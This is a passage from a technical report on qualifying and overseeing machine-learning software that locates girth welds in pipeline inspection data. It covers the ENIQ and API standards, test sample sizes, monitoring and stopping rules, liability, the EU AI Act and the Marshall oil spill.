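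| Run a blind trial that includes difficult flaws and types that were rare in the training data | Include faint welds, short repair pieces and welds beside sleeves |

The Colombian study would need more work to meet these recommendations, since Arizmendi and colleagues did not explain how they chose the non-weld points or define their error rate. ENIQ sets no minimum number of training examples but suggests showing how performance changes as the developer adds data. The Colombian team could probably supply this evidence by publishing the results from its smaller training files.

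ENIQ expects developers to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning, because nobody can justify each of a model's internal settings. It also warns that a model may miss a signal that any inspector would notice. The contractor should therefore test the model on plenty of welds from unfamiliar pipe that inspectors find easy to judge, as well as on difficult ones.

Traditional qualification uses open trials, in which the staff know where the flaws are, to test whether the procedure works, and blind trials to test whether the staff can apply it. For machine learning, Recommended Practice 13 combines the two into a single blind trial, on the grounds that the operator's role is smaller. Its flow chart still includes blind qualification for human analysts. That step is essential for a referral arrangement, where the inspector makes fewer decisions but gets the hardest ones.

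### What changed in the 2026 methodology

ENIQ's guidance on machine learning supplements its general methodology, the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*, which reached its fifth issue in April 2026. The only change in that issue that concerns machine learning is the addition of Recommended Practice 13 to the list of supporting documents. Other changes include a new section on setting up the qualification body (the independent panel that assesses an inspection), a section on the information needed at the start, and a flow chart.

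The preference in the new issue is still for open trials of procedures and equipment, with separate trials for staff, because this helps identify where any weakness lies. The issue contains no guidance on how to reconcile this with the single blind trial in Recommended Practice 13. A contractor can get most of the benefit of both by running one blind trial and reporting the model's errors separately from the inspectors', as in the table of invented results.

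Two older parts of the methodology matter more for weld location than anything new in the fifth issue. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not fully describe the decision steps, because the result could depend too much on the expert's experience. The Colombian proposal would fail this requirement because it leaves doubtful points to the expert's experience. A written order of work, like the one suggested earlier for referred points, would be a first step toward meeting it.

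ENIQ also says that qualification is impossible if nobody can specify what the inspection should find. Girth welds are easy to specify, so a contractor can demonstrate that an arrangement finds them in certain kinds of pipe. The contractor cannot demonstrate that the arrangement's screens will catch every unfamiliar object, because "anything unusual in the pipe" is hard to specify.

According to ENIQ's methodology, inspectors should take the test under working conditions, including the usual time limits, if the aim is to validate the whole process. ENIQ cautions that even then, qualification alone cannot guarantee that they will perform well on the job, so it also recommends audits, repeat inspections and freedom from excessive time pressure.

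Lloyd's Register, a British company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has also issued guidance on machine learning in non-destructive examination. It covers validation, deployment and governance. It also covers cybersecurity and model explainability, which get little attention in ENIQ's recommendations. The guidance is advisory and does not replace existing qualification requirements, so it would supplement a test like ENIQ's.

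### The standards for in-line inspection

The main US standard for in-line inspection is API 1163, from the American Petroleum Institute. The institute published the first edition in 2005, five years after the Piney Point accident. The third edition, *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2021), covers procedures, personnel, equipment and "associated software", a term broad enough to include a weld finder. The edition's scope and list of contents do not mention machine learning. The standard sets requirements for the qualification process but does not prescribe how to meet them, and it allows for future technologies.

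API 1163 treats detection and location accuracy separately, and its example template for a tool's specification has a table for each. A contractor could add girth welds to such a template, with a promised detection rate, a limit on false calls and a position tolerance. The standard makes the operator responsible for confirming the inspection results, and the operator can do this by comparing them with its records, an earlier inspection or field measurements.

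The standard has three levels of validation. Oldfield explains in *Validation of ILI performance using in-field data* that the first two show whether a tool probably met its specification, while the third measures how it performed on a particular run. Only the third would provide an actual miss rate for welds, and it would need the most field data.

The eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, cites the older second edition for both liquid and gas pipelines. That edition dates from 2013, and API reaffirmed it in 2018. An operator that follows only that edition is using a text older than most modern weld finders.

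The Pipeline Operators Forum publishes its documents free of charge. Its main specification for in-line inspection is now called POF 100, under a numbering system introduced in 2021 (Espiner, 2022). According to the Forum's *Field verification procedures for ILI* (2021), many operators use a dig only to confirm the reported feature, not to assess the inspection as a whole. This matters for weld location because a crew that finds the expected corrosion may fill in the trench without noting an unlisted weld two metres away.

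| Document | Latest edition | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| ENIQ Recommended Practice 13 | 2021 | Its main subject |
| ENIQ methodology | April 2026 | Refers to Recommended Practice 13 |
| Lloyd's Register guidance | Undated | Its main subject |
| API 1163 | September 2021 | Covers software in general, with no section on machine learning |
| POF 310, on field verification | December 2023 | Not mentioned in the Forum's announcement |
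| POF 330, on testing inspection tools | January 2026 | Not mentioned in the Forum's announcement |

GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, still listed the 2021 edition of the API standard as current in mid-2026. API normally reviews its standards every five years and can extend that once by up to two years, so a revision could come soon. The Pipeline Operators Forum announced no new edition of POF 100 between December 2021 and January 2026.

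Evidence about metal loss shows why operators should not rely on a published specification. Irth's analysis, *API 1163 3rd Edition*, compared predicted depths with field measurements and found that only one of 21 inspection providers met a common specification, which requires depth to be within 10 percentage points in 80% of cases. Irth has an interest in the subject because it sells software to pipeline operators, and measuring depth is harder than finding a girth weld. Even so, predicted weld locations also need to be checked against field measurements.

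The industry can do this on a large scale. PPSA's *State of Integrity at PPIM 2025* (2025), from the trade association for pipeline inspection tools, describes 81,497 anomalies with both a predicted depth and a depth measured in the field. If field crews had also recorded each girth weld they exposed, and each length of pipe without one, the same trenches could have provided the largest test of weld location so far.

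### How many welds a test needs

In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren argues that engineers need statistical bounds on a technique's performance before they can use it in safety calculations. Lindgren works on aircraft inspection for the US Air Force, but the calculations are the same for welds.

Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the arrangement misses fewer than 1% of welds. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding all n welds in a test would be 0.99ⁿ. The test has to make that chance 5% or less:

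n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The operator therefore needs 299 independent welds with no misses. If the test allows one miss, the requirement is

0.99ⁿ + n(0.01)(0.99)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

which takes 473 welds. The last column of the next table gives the chance that a good arrangement, one that really misses only one weld in 300, would pass.

| Misses allowed | Welds needed | Chance that a good arrangement passes |
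|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 37% |
| 1 | 473 | 53% |
| 2 | 628 | 65% |
| 3 | 773 | 74% |

The smallest test is a poor choice for the contractor, because an arrangement that misses only a third as many welds as allowed would fail it almost two times out of three. The larger tests are just as likely to fail an arrangement that misses 1% of welds, but less likely to fail a good one.

The operator and contractor must agree on the number of welds and the permitted misses before testing. If they plan to test 299 welds but add 174 more whenever they find one miss, to try to pass the 473-weld test, an arrangement with a true miss rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

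A stricter target requires testing many more welds. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 welds with no misses, about as many as the whole Colombian line contains.

These figures assume independent welds. Welds on one line share a tool, a pipe wall and often a construction crew, so their errors tend to occur together. If the correlation between misses on the same line is ρ, and the test takes k welds from each line, the number of welds needed grows by a factor of roughly

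1 + (k − 1)ρ

With an illustrative correlation of 0.05 and 100 welds per line, the factor is 5.95, and the zero-miss test needs about 1,780 welds from 18 lines. With 20 welds per line, the factor is 1.95, and the test needs about 583 welds from 30 lines. Verifying a few welds on many lines is therefore better than verifying many welds on a few, although finding 30 suitable lines may be harder than digging more holes on one line.

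The test has to measure false calls as well as misses. The same formulas apply to both, but plain pipe is so common that a test with enough welds will normally have enough plain stretches too.

### Warning signs in service

Test results apply only to conditions similar to those tested, and excavations reveal later problems slowly. ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate as an early warning. If the data differ from the model's training data, all its errors are likely to increase, and it has far more chances to make a false call than to miss a defect.

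For example, 10 km of pipe might have 833 welds and 9,167 one-metre stretches without a weld. If the miss rate doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, missed welds would rise from about 2.5 to 5, which nobody could distinguish from chance. If the false-call rate doubled from 1% to 2%, false calls would rise from about 92 to 183. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 92 + 3√92, or about 121, though a contractor should allow a wider margin if false calls tend to cluster.

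ENIQ's argument does not hold for every model. The kind of support vector machine used in Colombia may label unfamiliar signals "no weld" with high confidence, which would lower the false-call rate while raising the miss rate. The contractor should therefore investigate a sharp fall in the false-call rate as well as a rise, and count the apparent double-length pipes that missed welds usually produce.

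The share of points referred to the inspector is available as soon as the software finishes. The share of labels the inspector overrides comes later, after the review, and depends on both the model and the inspector.

| What changes | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More false calls | Unfamiliar pipe, a noisy sensor, many recent repairs | Whether the calls cluster in one part of the line |
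| Fewer weld calls per kilometre | Missed welds, a failed sensor, longer pipes | Double-length gaps and the pipe tally |
| More points referred | Unfamiliar data, unusual tool speed | Which screen or limit caused the referrals |
| Fewer points referred | Clearer signals, or an overconfident model | A larger random sample of accepted labels |
| More labels overridden | A worse model, or an inspector who distrusts it | Planted points with correct labels |
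| Fewer labels overridden | A better model, or an inspector who accepts labels too readily | Planted points with wrong labels |

Calibrated probabilities also give an expected number of overrides. If the software refers 200 points to an inspector and its labels for them have an average 20% chance of being wrong, a good inspector should override about 40. A count of 80 or 10 would need an explanation, even if the override rate had been steady for years.

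Digs and random checks of accepted labels are the only direct evidence about confident errors. This evidence accumulates slowly. Even 50 randomly chosen welds, all correctly listed, are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8%. A single confident error can still be informative if its cause could recur. If a dig shows that the software mistook a sleeve for a weld, the contractor should look for similar signals elsewhere on the line and in earlier reports.

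### When to stop using the model

The contractor and operator should agree on the stopping rules before the model goes into service, when neither has a deadline to meet. Automatic acceptance should stop at once if a sensor fails, a new type of tool comes into use, or false calls or referrals jump without explanation.

For random checks, the rule can be a threshold number of errors. Suppose the parties will tolerate errors in 1% of accepted "weld" labels, and an inspector checks 300. At that error rate, the inspector would find three mistakes on average, and the chance of finding eight or more is only about 1%. Eight mistakes would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is above 1%. Four or five would justify checking a larger sample but little else.

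The inspector can stop using the model on only part of the line. If, for example, the problem comes from a 3 km section where the tool travelled too fast, the inspector can analyse that section in full and keep using the model elsewhere. If nobody can find the cause, an inspector should analyse the entire recording. The contractor should also tell the operator which earlier tallies came from the same version of the model, since they may contain the same error.

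### Retraining and new tests

A model that learns from inspectors' corrections may improve, but it is no longer the model that passed the test. ENIQ describes keeping the qualified version frozen for use in inspections while a second copy learns from the new data. Nobody uses the second copy's results in an inspection until it passes its own qualification.

The general methodology has a similar rule for procedures and equipment. A certificate can last indefinitely, but ENIQ says the qualification body should assess every technical change. Editorial changes that could not affect performance are exempt. For a weld finder, technical changes would include new training data, a new calibration curve, different signal filtering and an update to the tool's sensors. EPRI's on-site retraining at a nuclear plant would also count, even though it used only three files.

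A change in the pipeline can affect a model's results as much as a change in the software. ENIQ limits each qualification to stated ranges of "essential parameters", the conditions that strongly affect the inspection result. For locating welds, these would probably include pipe diameter, wall thickness and tool speed. A contractor who tested a model on 12-inch pipe should test it again before accepting its labels on 36-inch pipe.

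Some changes can be tested without a full trial. If the contractor widens the referral band, it can use the saved scores from the last test to identify the additional points the software would have referred. Inspectors then need to judge only those points, provided they have not already learned the answers. After retraining the software, the contractor can run the old and new versions on the same recording and check every point where the labels differ. This shows which version is better on that recording, but not how many errors they share, so the new version still needs a blind test.

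That test needs fresh data. Once developers have seen which welds the model missed, they can train the next version to find those particular welds, so a good score on the same set no longer proves much. The contractor should keep data from several verified pipelines in reserve and add each pipeline's data to the training set after its results become known.

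## Who answers for the decision

Published guidance disagrees about who is responsible when a false weld in the pipe tally sends a crew to the wrong pipe. Lloyd's Register leaves responsibility for the outcome of an inspection with qualified people and their organisations. EPRI makes the qualified inspector responsible for the final decision on everything the software flags. But according to ENIQ, if the inspector sees only the flagged areas, responsibility for the rest passes to the model.

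The Colombian proposal raises the same problem, because most of the model's labels would go into the tally without review. The question is also unsettled in other kinds of inspection. Bertovic (2025), in *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, names responsibility as one of the major challenges of bringing AI into the field.

### What a model can take over

A model can take over a task, but it cannot be held responsible for the result, because it cannot pay compensation or lose a certificate. ENIQ's statement makes more sense as advice about testing, since it comes from a passage on how much of an inspection system needs qualification. In practice, the tests should concentrate on whether the model detects and locates flaws, because nobody will check the areas it leaves unflagged.

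EPRI's position covers only the signals that the model flags. To address the rest, EPRI proposes a qualification exam in which the examiners first check whether the model has flagged every flawed region. If it has missed one, the exam ends in failure before the inspector sees any data. EPRI ran its reactor-lid model on more than five times the data that a traditional qualification of this kind requires, and the model flagged every flawed region. It also flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, because the test pieces were full of flaws.

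This kind of exam avoids testing inspectors on flaws they had no chance to see, but it does not settle who answers for a miss in service. A fair approach is for each party to answer for what it could have controlled:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, testing, description of the model | Hiding or overlooking known weaknesses |
| Inspection contractor | Referral limits, staffing, deadlines | Labels that nobody reviewed, and reviews done in too little time |
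| Inspector | Judgement on referred points | Careless decisions on those points |
| Pipeline operator | Repair records, choice of contractor, excavations | Wrong records, and relying on the tally without checking it |

In the earlier hypothetical test on 12 km of pipe, it would be unfair to blame the inspector for the six missed welds that the software never referred, and doing so would not prevent future misses.

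The table suggests who should answer for a decision and does not describe the law. Who pays for a wasted excavation depends largely on the contract between the operator and the inspection contractor, which may limit the contractor's liability.

### Certificates for inspectors and analysts

*Crack Detection and Management* (Potts, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2019) describes in-line inspection, supported by examination in the trench, as a critical way to manage cracks in pipelines. The two jobs have separate certificates.

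ISO 9712 is the international standard for certifying people in non-destructive testing methods such as ultrasound and radiography, so it is more relevant to the field inspector. An independent body examines the candidate, but the employer must still authorise them to do the work. The standard has three levels. Someone at Level 2 can carry out tests under an established procedure and interpret the results, and at Level 3 they can also write and approve procedures.

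ANSI/ASNT ILI-PQ, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, covers the people who run in-line tools and analyse their recordings. It is the more relevant standard for the inspector who judges a doubtful weld.

Both standards certify people, not models. An analyst could earn a certificate without ever having to catch a model's mistake, so a contractor should test that skill separately, for example by planting wrong labels in the model's output.

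A report on an Enbridge pipeline at the Straits of Mackinac, Michigan, shows how contractors record who did the work. Tan, who wrote the report for the contractor PII after a magnetic inspection in 2013, lists three people with their roles: a data analyst, a report checker and a quality checker. All three held Level 2 certificates. The contractor had matched the girth welds to Enbridge's list, and Enbridge approved them on 13 November 2013.

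This is a good approach for weld location because the operator formally accepted the weld list before relying on it. But if an entry on the list later proved false, an investigator would need to know who had decided on that entry and what they had looked at.

### The operator's duties in the United States

US federal regulations let the operator of an oil or other hazardous liquid pipeline hire a contractor to do required work, but the operator remains responsible for compliance (49 CFR 195.10). This is true whether the contractor's analyst or software labelled the weld.

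The regulations also require operators to follow two industry standards, API 1163 and ILI-PQ, in mandatory in-line inspections. For these US inspections, the operator therefore has a legal duty to make sure its contractor's analysts meet ILI-PQ, which contractors elsewhere may follow only because a customer asks for it.

Stricter rules apply where a spill could affect a town, a source of drinking water or another sensitive area. The operator must combine all available information about the pipe, and a qualified person must review the results. The operator normally has 180 days after an inspection to get enough information to decide whether a condition threatens the pipeline. If it cannot meet that deadline, it must notify PHMSA and say when it expects to have the information.

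The deadline limits how long doubt about a weld can go unresolved. If the doubt prevents a crew from finding severe corrosion, the operator cannot wait until the next inspection to resolve it.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but most of its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

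None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postponed the part of the Act that contains these duties. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure.
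- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

The first date might matter for a weld finder that analyses a recording in an office after the tool has left the pipe, but the second is unlikely to. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions that a system must meet to fall within this category. It must be a "safety component", it must serve the management and operation of listed infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The list includes the supply of gas but not oil, so a weld finder for a crude oil pipeline should fall outside the category.

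Whether software for gas pipelines is high-risk depends mainly on what counts as a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that analyses operating data to predict when a gas pipeline will need maintenance. McCann FitzGerald lists this tool as not high-risk, because the pipeline's other safety systems keep working independently. But the firm also reports that a system has a safety function if it detects maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if ignored. Software that finds cracks fits that description much better than software that finds welds.

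A weld finder could still qualify as a safety component. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be one if its failure would endanger people or property, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. A false weld might create such a danger if it led a crew away from severe corrosion, although the crew would normally notice that the corrosion was missing.

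Cuatrecasas points out that human involvement does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, so a system that sends doubtful points to an inspector could still be high-risk.

The gas company may be a designated critical entity, but the contractor that runs the software probably is not. If the contractor counts as the user, the condition about critical entities could exempt the weld finder from rules that might apply if the gas company ran the same software.

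Weld location on a gas line is probably not high-risk, but a developer can't be certain of this because the examples come from draft guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) also state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline. It is unclear whether routine retraining of a weld finder would count as a significant design change. Developers who want to prepare early also have little guidance. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

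The next table separates the law from the advice.

| Document | Status | Main point for a weld finder |
|---|---|---|
| US pipeline safety regulations | Binding | The operator remains responsible for work it contracts out |
| ILI-PQ | Binding for in-line inspections that US rules require, otherwise voluntary | Analysts need certification |
| ISO 9712 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Field inspectors need certification |
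| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably do not cover weld location |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | Help to predict how regulators will read the Act |
| ENIQ, EPRI and Lloyd's Register | Advice | Differ on who answers for unflagged areas |

### The Marshall oil spill

On 25 July 2010, a 30-inch (76 cm) Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. It released about 3.2 million litres of crude oil into wetlands and the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil. Two years later, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) traced the rupture to cracks that an in-line inspection had detected five years earlier.

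The case shows what can happen when a reviewer changes a label and others rely on it, although it involved no machine-learning model and the task was to classify cracks, not to find welds. Algorithms selected and sized the signals, and a data analyst then classified them.

The contractor, PII, had inspected the line in 2005 with an ultrasonic crack tool and reported 7,257 features. Six of them were on the pipe that later broke. A junior analyst classified all six as "crack fields", meaning clusters of small cracks. During a final quality check, a supervisor changed them to "crack-like", meaning single cracks. The NTSB does not explain why.

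The change mattered because Enbridge used a different rule for each label. One feature, 131 cm long, eventually grew into the rupture.

| Label | Enbridge's rule for excavation | Result for the 131 cm feature |
|---|---|---|
| Crack-like (supervisor) | Depth over 40% of the wall, or a predicted failure pressure below the line's test pressure | No excavation |
| Crack field (junior analyst) | Longest single crack at least 6.4 cm, or depth of 25 to 40% of the wall | Longest crack 8.9 cm, so Enbridge would probably have excavated |

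After the accident, PII re-examined the recording and agreed with the junior analyst about all six features. The reviewer had introduced the error. Sending the disagreement to another person, as is done in steam generator inspection, might have caught it. Enbridge could also have applied the stricter rule if the final report had shown both labels.

Enbridge's own calculations should still have led it to excavate. It ignored the tool's margin of error when it estimated how deep the cracks were. It used the crack tool's figure of 7.2 mm for the pipe wall's thickness instead of the nominal 6.4 mm. It also did not add the depth of the corrosion around the cracks, although a 2004 inspection had measured corrosion there. The NTSB repeated the calculation and found that correcting any one of these errors, or using the same safety margin for cracks as for corrosion, would have put the feature on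 the excavation list even with the wrong label.

The NTSB listed PII's misclassification among its findings but left it out of the statement of probable cause. In that statement, the agency blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge for making the rupture and prolonged release possible, and said PHMSA contributed through weak rules on cracks and ineffective oversight. The NTSB made recommendations to Enbridge and PHMSA, but none to PII.

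The NTSB treated misclassification as a normal risk of in-line inspection that the operator should have planned for, even though it considered that Enbridge had met PHMSA's regulations. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for a wrong label. An operator that accepts a weld finder's tally should likewise expect some wrong labels and have a way of catching those that matter. The NTSB's findings do not settle who owes money, however, because US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

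Delays by the contractor did not excuse the operator either. After another inspection of the same line, in 2007, Enbridge restricted the pressure more than 460 days after the 180-day deadline. It explained that PII had revised and reissued the report. The NTSB accepted that contractors affect whether operators meet the deadline, but pointed out that Enbridge could have acted on some of the data, which had been sound from the start.

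### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this impossible position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it, while the system and the organisation behind it escape criticism.

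An inspector who signs for a model's labels could easily have too little time to check them. Suppose the software refers 300 points and the contractor allows one eight-hour day for the review. That leaves 96 seconds per point to read the trace, check the tally and look for repairs. At five minutes per point, the review would take 25 hours. An inspector this short of time will probably accept most of the labels, and inspectors are prone to accept wrong answers even when they have enough time.

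The signature may also cover much more than the inspector has seen. In *AI and the Inspector's Eye*, Pepper (2026), a veteran welding inspector, imagines software that screens hundreds of radiographs and highlights about 3% for closer examination. The certified inspector confirms the findings and signs the report. If the software misses a flaw in the rest, the signature makes the inspector look responsible for images they had no reason to open.

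Events in Enbridge's control room show that formal authority is not enough. The leak-detection software raised alarms after the rupture, but the analyst responsible for checking them decided they were false alarms caused by a gap in the column of oil. The supervisor on call had the authority to refuse another restart but accepted the analyst's explanation and approved it. The company's two restarts of the line released 81% of the spilled oil. The supervisor's approval added no protection because it rested entirely on the analyst's judgement.

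There is still a good argument for having a named person sign. If nobody signs, the contractor can blame the software, the developer can blame the way the contractor used it, and the operator can blame the contractor. A person who must sign has a reason to ask for the missing repair record or another day's work, and the operator can call that person with questions about a weld. Pepper argues that inspectors also contribute an understanding of the pipe's surroundings and of what a failure would do, which the software lacks.

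Both arguments are right about different kinds of signature. A named signatory is useful if that person can refuse to sign and has the time and data to make a real decision. Otherwise the name mainly protects the organisation. Each signature should therefore cover only what the person controlled:

- The inspector signs for the referred points they reviewed, and marks any they did not reach as unreviewed.
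- A manager at the contractor signs for the referral limits, the time allowed and the labels that nobody reviewed.
- An engineer at the operator signs to accept the tally, after seeing the estimated number of errors in it.

The inspector's signature should mean that they reviewed each point properly, not that every decision is correct. With an error rate of 5%, a careful inspector would get about 15 of the 300 points wrong. The contractor should not discipline anyone for errors at the expected rate, or inspectors will start leaving every difficult point open.

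### What the decision record should hold

The earlier example of an override shows what an inspector might write for one weld. For assigning responsibility, six entries matter most.

| Entry | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version of the model, calibration curve and referral limits | Which other tallies may contain the same error |
| Probability | The model's original probability and label | Whether the point should have gone to an inspector |
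| Data seen | The traces the inspector opened, and whether they had already seen the label | Whether the inspector misread the signal or never had it |
| Records used | The pipe tally, repair records and earlier inspections, with their dates | Whether an operator's outdated record caused the mistake |
| Reason for override | Both labels and the evidence for changing one to the other | Whether the change was reasonable at the time |
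| Name | The person who decided, their certification and the date | Who can explain the decision |

The override entry should cover changes to another person's label as well as changes to the model's. At Marshall, the decisive change was to another person's label, and a written reason would have given Enbridge or a second analyst something to check.

Software can fill in most of the record for points that nobody reviews. The record would list "none" under data seen and name the manager who approved the referral limits, making it obvious which parts of the tally rest on the model alone.

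The contractor should keep these records, along with the raw recording, for at least as long as anyone uses the tally. Where the EU's high-risk rules apply, organisations must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is much too short for a pipeline. The pipeline at Marshall ruptured five years after the wrong label, and PII could correct the label afterwards only because it still had the original signals.
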